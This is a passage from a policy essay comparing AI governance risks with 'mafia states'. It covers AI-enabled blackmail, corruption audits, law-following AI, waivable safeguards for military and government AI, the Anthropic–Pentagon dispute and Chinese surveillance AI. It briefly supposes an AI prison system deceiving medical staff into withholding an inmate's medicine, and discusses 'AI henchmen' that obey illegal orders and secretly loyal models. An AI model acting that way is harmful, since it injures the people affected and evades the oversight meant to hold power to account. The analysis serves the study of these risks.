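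Cheap monitoring would also increase the number of offences a ruler could use against people. Forethought points out that governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected rules against opponents alone. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a milder case in which regulators automatically check every website for breaches of data-protection law, and so could enforce the rules far more aggressively than legislators intended. A corrupt government with such a system could practise what Ledeneva calls suspended punishment with a complete record of everyone's offences.

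Other uses of AI might weaken blackmail. The ruler in Choy's model controls whether the public learns of a crime, but journalists and political rivals can also use AI to search for evidence. Realistic fake video also makes denial easier. Kuchma said that someone had doctored the recordings from his office, and more people might believe such a claim today. An official who expects the public to believe his denial has less reason to give in to blackmail. But a ruler could also use fakes to blackmail honest officials, who until now had little to fear from kompromat.

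### AI that looks for corruption

An honest government could use the same technology to catch its own corrupt officials. In the 2025 article *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, the economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities to predict where auditors would find corruption. In their simulation, audits guided by the predictions found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

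This is good evidence that ordinary accounts contain signs of corruption. It is weaker evidence of how well such a tool would work in regular use, because mayors who learned what the model looks for could change how they record their spending.

The effect of the predictions also depends on who receives them. In Brazil, the audits are run by a federal agency whose head the president appoints. The same predictions, however accurate, could help an honest president send auditors to the suspect towns and publish what they found, or help a dishonest one keep the findings secret and use them to pressure the mayors before an election.

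Software can also check officials' assets by comparing what they declare with registers of land, cars and companies, as Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency does automatically. But the software can only flag discrepancies, which investigators and prosecutors then have to pursue. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament gave the prosecutor general, a presidential appointee, power over the country's independent anti-corruption investigators and prosecutors. The law didn't affect the software, but it could have let the prosecutor general decide what happened to the cases it flagged. Parliament reversed the decision nine days later, after street protests and pressure from the European Union.

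Albania's Diella offers little evidence so far, because it is unclear whether it makes any procurement decisions.

AI audits are most useful against a ruler when people he does not control can run them. A newspaper or an opposition party can analyse tenders and contracts that the government publishes in full. It usually can't analyse tax files or bank records, which are likely to contain the best evidence of illicit rents.

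### How quickly governments will automate

Governments may take decades to hand over this much work, even if the technology arrives soon. Officials have to change laws, contracts and old computer systems, and public-sector unions may resist. Weak performance on tasks that need judgement would slow adoption further. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

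Forethought replies that competition between armies could rush the adoption of AI, and that a war or another emergency could let a leader deploy it with little oversight. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a government may need AI to supervise private AI systems, because people alone will not be able to judge what the most capable systems are doing, and that it may also feel pressed to keep up with foreign governments.

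Davidson thinks a leader would not have to automate everything. A leader might succeed with a tenth of the armed forces loyal to him if the rest did nothing, since soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. This depends heavily on the rest staying passive. Hungarian officers who saw a former chief of staff join the opposition had some reason to expect that others would not back Orbán.

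Corruption could still be at least as useful if automation is slow, because there would be a longer period in which a few people decide which systems the government adopts, and bribing one of them is most effective during that period. But slow automation would also give courts, legislators and journalists more time to notice what those people had approved.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that governments use only AI agents that refuse illegal orders. They call agents that would follow such orders "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law for a superior may go to prison, but that threat would not deter an AI henchman, which would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

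In one example, a prison warden punishes an inmate by withholding medicine until his eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the inmate can sue the warden personally under a federal civil rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the staff did not know, and the state may be immune. The workshop proceedings add that immunity and the prospect of a pardon already protect many human officials, which makes it more important to prevent illegal acts than to punish them later.

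*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to agency law, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI designed to treat the law as binding would obey it even when nobody could punish a breach, and might respect its purpose as well as its wording.

An AI prosecutor would be hard for a mafia state to control because it has no use for a bribe and no past crimes to hide. A corrupt network would have to target the people who write the AI's instructions or decide which files it receives.

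But much of what a mafia state does is legal. In the ESMA case, the tax audit was lawful and parliament passed the amendments that ruined the company. Law-following AI would have carried out the audit and enforced the amendments. A human inspector might at least have asked why the company was being audited just after its owner refused to sell. Law-following AI therefore protects people from officials who break the law, but much less from a ruler who controls the legislature.

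Someone also has to decide what the law means. If AI systems defer to a court, a ruler who packs the court controls them all. If they rely on their own reading, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that works on every copy at once. Davidson suggested that the systems could predict what judges acting in good faith would decide. That would help against a packed court, but it would give a lot of power to whoever taught the systems what good faith is.

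Strict obedience could also prevent changes that later generations would welcome. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break with Britain. Davidson agreed that building today's law into the army and the civil service might lock in too much.

### Rival developers

Competition between developers makes exclusive access less likely, because a ruler's opponents could turn to a rival company's AI. It also makes secret loyalties easier to find. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would help a lot. Each company's AI could inspect the other's, and a military robot could run on one company's system while the other company's system could shut it down.

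Competition does much less to prevent singular loyalty. The government decides what software runs on its own machines, and its opponents can't install a different version. Several suppliers could even help a president who wants obedient AI. If one company refuses to remove its safeguards, he can go to another, as Montesinos could with legislators who asked for too much. Davidson expects companies to be in a weak position to resist such demands.

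The companies also depend on many of the same suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that could pressure those four companies would have some influence over almost every developer.

### Safeguards that a corrupt official could waive

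Forethought recommends safeguards for both developers and governments. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them. But removing some of them requires other people's consent, and Forethought thinks many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The last column of the table is an inference from how officials got around other checks.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | How a corrupt official could get round it |
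|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid the government to misuse AI | Singular loyalty | Buy from a company with looser terms |
| Published rules for how a model behaves, including obedience to the law | Singular loyalty | Order a separate government version with different rules |
| Control of military AI divided among several officers | One person commanding enough force for a coup | Give all the posts to people who depend on the same patron |
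| Several suppliers of military AI | Secret loyalty | Declare an emergency and buy from one |
| Independent audits of models and training data | Secret loyalty | Choose a lenient auditor, or refuse access on security grounds |
| Reports to legislators from all major parties | Exclusive access and hidden misuse | Classify or delay the reports |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden misuse | Decline to prosecute those who retaliate |

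An official can waive several of these checks with a signature and a plausible reason. Emergency purchases and secrecy rules have legitimate uses, so outsiders would struggle to tell an abuse from a sensible exception. Contract terms are stronger because the government cannot rewrite them alone, but a large customer can press a company to change them. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot".

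Rules that require several approvals are the most vulnerable to the mafia-state bond. These rules work because a would-be dictator is unlikely to persuade several independent people. If the same network holds compromising material on all three officers who must approve an order, the rule adds little protection.

Transparency requirements are harder to waive completely, as long as outsiders know what they should receive. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that the company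 had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A law could give government testers the same right, so that a minister who hid a test result could not also hide that he had done so.

Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI. A defence minister who answered to the ruler would not use the switch against him, so a legislature that wanted protection from its own government would have to give the switch to someone the ruler could neither dismiss nor blackmail.

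## How the AI industry differs from a mafia state

Unlike Hungary's favoured businessmen, who owed their fortunes to Orbán, frontier AI companies don't owe theirs to any one politician. They compete with each other and sometimes fight the government in court. Officials may also give way for reasons unrelated to illegal income. These differences weaken the comparison with a mafia state, but they don't guarantee that a government's checks will work.

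### Who depends on whom

In Magyar's account of the mafia state, businessmen owe their success to the ruler, who can also ruin them. By contrast, the leading AI developers sell to customers all over the world and know things about their products that no government knows. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes how such companies can weaken a state. They can threaten to move to a country with looser rules. They can also withhold technical details, and a regulator that can't build a frontier model has to ask the developer how it works. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose the size and training methods of GPT-4.

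If developers controlled officials in this way, it would be state capture, not a mafia state. South Africa under Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, is an example of capture from outside government, by the Gupta brothers, three businessmen who had moved there from India and become close to Zuma and his family. A commission of inquiry led by Raymond Zondo, then the deputy chief justice, heard more than 300 witnesses between 2018 and 2022. It concluded that state capture had tainted about 57 billion rand (roughly $3.5 billion) of public spending, and that the Guptas' network had received at least 15 billion rand of this. It also accepted evidence from Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, that one of the brothers had offered him 600 million rand to take over the finance ministry and work with the family. Jonas refused the offer. The Guptas and Zuma have denied wrongdoing.

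The commission's findings on the tax service, SARS, are the most useful for AI, because SARS was a respected agency with expert staff. Zuma appointed an ally, Tom Moyane, to run it in 2014. According to Shapshak's *Zondo*, Moyane had met the American consultancy Bain & Company many months earlier to plan what they would do there. The State Capture Commission (2022) noted in its chapter on SARS that consultants were used to justify changes that the capture required. SARS awarded Bain contracts worth more than 160 million rand (about $10 million) irregularly and without open competition, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo calls for public appointment process for future Sars heads*.

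Zondo found that the restructuring, selective appointments and dismissals, and a "pervasive culture of fear and bullying" had deliberately weakened the agency, according to DispatchLIVE's *Zuma and Moyane played critical role in dismantling Sars* (2022). He thought this was done because the agency's investigators stood in the way of organised crime, the Mail & Guardian reported. Moyane has consistently denied wrongdoing, according to Engineering News' *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*. Bain repaid its fees and said it had never knowingly supported state capture.

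In 2018 the Constitutional Court found that Zuma had in effect bought the chief prosecutor, Mxolisi Nxasana, out of office with a payment of 17.3 million rand. It also ruled that the appointment of Nxasana's successor, Shaun Abrahams, was invalid. In 2016 Abrahams had announced fraud charges against the finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, who had clashed with the Guptas. Abrahams dropped the charges within three weeks.

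The courts have dealt with the consultancies more successfully than with the politicians. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay over $122 million to settle an American case about bribes to officials at South Africa's state transport and power companies. South Africa's treasury had already banned Bain from public contracts for ten years. Zuma went to prison in 2021, but for contempt of court for refusing to testify to the commission. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates declined to extradite two of the Gupta brothers.

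South Africa's experience suggests that outsiders can disable an agency without controlling the whole state if the person who appoints its head helps them. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that the commission called the tax agency, SARS, one of the few cases in which President Zuma was directly and personally involved in taking over a public body. But this kind of capture ends when the patron leaves. Zuma resigned in February 2018, and his successor suspended the head of SARS, Moyane, the next month and later dismissed him.

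An AI developer would be in a stronger position than the Guptas, because it would still have its customers and expertise after a friendly president left office. The next government would probably need the developer's help to understand its models. The developer also wouldn't need to hire a consultancy to give a weak regulator a professional excuse. Its own engineers could say a test was unnecessary, and few officials could prove them wrong.

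### Wealth that can leave

Mafia states mostly divide up existing wealth, such as state land, public contracts and EU grants. The owner of ESMA, the Hungarian advertising company, could not move his billboards abroad. A frontier AI developer depends on researchers whom foreign rivals would hire, on chips made largely in Taiwan, and on investors who expect the company to grow. If a ruler forced its owners to sell it to his friends, the company might lose all three and have little of value left beyond its offices.

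Investors restrained Zuma in this way at least once. In December 2015 he replaced his finance minister with a little-known member of parliament. The currency and bank shares fell so sharply that he replaced the new minister after four days.

But a ruler who wants AI for political control can be a good customer of the companies that make it instead of robbing them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such purchases had helped both the government and the companies in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. About 28,000 of the contracts were between these companies and police or other security bodies. In one, a city police force in the north-east ordered a system able to recognise at least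 30 million people.

The economists first found that local unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A booming local economy might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the economists repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and protests elsewhere in China. This gave a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

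It was harder to test whether the technology worked. Police bought facial recognition where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison would have made it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that favoured unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in places that already had a lot of police AI than elsewhere. Increasing police AI by one standard deviation reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. Police forces that had bought AI also hired fewer people the following year and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

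The companies gained too. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

The evidence that the companies benefited is stronger than the evidence that AI suppressed unrest. The main estimate is a one-quarter reduction, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half. The economists also don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

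A later paper by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of those countries' institutions. This is only a correlation, and a government that was already dismantling its courts might also be more likely to buy surveillance technology.

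Beraja and colleagues' results show that productive companies and an authoritarian government can prosper together. The need to keep investors and engineers happy therefore protects a developer from theft, but it does not protect citizens from a government that is the developer's best customer. The results may not carry over fully to frontier AI. Chinese police could offer facial-recognition companies access to huge amounts of video of people's faces, which was very valuable to them. A government has less to offer a developer of general-purpose models, because that developer needs far more computing power and can find most of its customers elsewhere.

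### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A ruling network would find it hard to share its illegal gains with companies that are competing with one another and suing the government. The best example of a dispute with the government began in late 2025, when the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

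The two sides explained the dispute differently. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier could have a veto over the military, and that other suppliers had never raised such objections. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* also supports the government's position, arguing that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war.

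On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

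The department justified the designation in a four-page memo. It argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for a say in operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't reach or change a model once the department has it, and the government later backed away from its claim about a back door. The complaint about operational decisions referred to a December meeting. The department said Anthropic told officials there that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its two restrictions.

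Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a department official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US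 Supply-Risk Label*).

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it for defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

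In a mafia state, a company that refused the ruler might have faced a tax audit and a quiet offer to buy it. Anthropic argued its case in public and won a large part of it before a judge the president couldn't dismiss. The government also kept talking to the company about its newer model, Mythos, which suggests that each side still wanted something from the other.

The dispute nevertheless shows how a government could discipline a whole industry by punishing one company. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its rehearing request that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

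A rival deciding whether to refuse a similar demand would consider how much money it could lose. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the appeals court that the designation could cause cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Suppose a company has $2 billion at risk and an even chance that a court will step in before its customers leave. Its expected loss from refusing is $1 billion, five times the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. Even a company that was sure to win might have to wait, since Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the ban.

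Rivalry also made Anthropic easier to replace. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with it broke down. Despite the threat, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did several technology trade associations. It is harder to know whether any company quietly dropped a restriction it would otherwise have kept, because a company that gives in early has no reason to announce it.

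Competition among AI developers protects better against secret arrangements than against open pressure. A network that bribed one developer would risk exposure by the others. When a government openly threatens all of them, there is no secret to expose, and each company may gain by being the first to agree.

### Officials who have nothing to confess

Federal agencies began to carry out Trump's order against Anthropic within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended access to the company's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with the company, "per POTUS". Officials did not need to be bribed or blackmailed into this, because civil servants usually follow presidential orders that look lawful. Judge Lin later ruled that this order was unlawful.

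The same could happen to a check on frontier AI. An official might waive a safety test because she believes a two-month delay would let China take the lead. Singh and Reuel note that governments competing with rival states have a reason to give their own AI companies favourable rules or loopholes. Another official might treat a company leniently because its owners support her party. A third might think the model is dangerous but stay silent because she expects to lose her job if she speaks up. The bullying at South Africa's tax service shows that even a corrupt scheme may depend on the silence of frightened people who gain nothing from it.

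The table shows what investigators might notice instead of bribes, since these officials' bank accounts would contain none. It is an inference from the cases so far.

| Why the official gives way | Financial evidence | Likely pattern of decisions | What might change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared illegal gains | Unexplained income or assets | Lenient with the network's companies | A pardon in return for testimony |
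| Belief in a race with a rival state | None | Lenient with all domestic developers | Evidence that the race is less close, or the risk greater, than she thought |
| Party loyalty | None, or lawful donations | Lenient with allies and strict with critics | A superior from another party, or shared control of the decision |
| Fear | None | Changes with the latest signal from above | Protection from dismissal |

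The desertion formula shows why leniency would fail. Under it, a police officer with no rents and no past crimes would abandon the regime once the chance of collapse reached a threshold of 29 per cent. Suppose she also believes in the regime's cause, so that guilt and lost friendships would lower her payoff from deserting by 5 whether or not the regime survived. The top of the fraction then rises from 4 to 9 while the bottom stays at 14, which raises her threshold to 64 per cent. A pardon offers her nothing, so she would stay loyal at higher chances of collapse than the corrupt insider, whose threshold a pardon lowered to 50 per cent.

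A ruler can't control people as precisely through their beliefs as through bribes. An official who sincerely fears China might refuse to approve chip sales to a friend of the president if she thought the chips would end up there. Loyal party members can also turn against a leader who seems to have betrayed the party. A ruler who wants help with one particular company may still need an official he can pay or threaten.

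An official who lawfully carries out an elected government's policy of light regulation is doing her job, so some of these cases are not capture. A bribed official could give the same patriotic reasons as a sincere one, but her decisions might expose her if she treated the race with China as urgent only when a particular company applied.

Probably the most serious problem with using the mafia state as a model for AI is that a check can be disabled without the shared illegal gains that hold a mafia state together. In a rich country with a powerful president, other ways may be easier. A government could have honest prosecutors, complete asset declarations and generous rewards for informers, and its AI regulator could still fail because everyone at the regulator agreed with the president or was afraid of him.

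### Countries that use frontier AI without building it

Some people who worry about concentrated power expect the capture of government checks on AI to appear first in countries that import frontier models. These countries have few experts who could test a model and little influence over the companies that make it. Developers' protections may also not cover people who live there. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance, for example, covered Americans, and its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A foreign company that helped a ruler watch his opponents might break no law in its own country. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

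A small country may also hesitate to regulate companies it needs. The technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of Singapore's economic output in 2024, and Singh and Reuel suggest that a country so dependent on it may avoid strict oversight for fear that companies will leave.

However, the best evidence on AI and political control suggests the opposite. It comes from China, which builds its own systems and whose police were buying facial recognition well before most of the world. A ruler who relies on a foreign model also has to worry that the supplier will cut him off, as Anthropic did to users of two models after the US export order of June 2026. A model that anyone can download would remove that risk, since its developer can't take back the copies.

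The claim is more convincing for surveillance than for capturing checks on AI developers. A corrupt government that imports AI could use it against its own citizens, and it might have no AI regulator to capture first. But it couldn't stop American or European officials from inspecting the company that built the model. A group that wanted to escape those inspections would have to capture officials where the developers work or sell most of their products.
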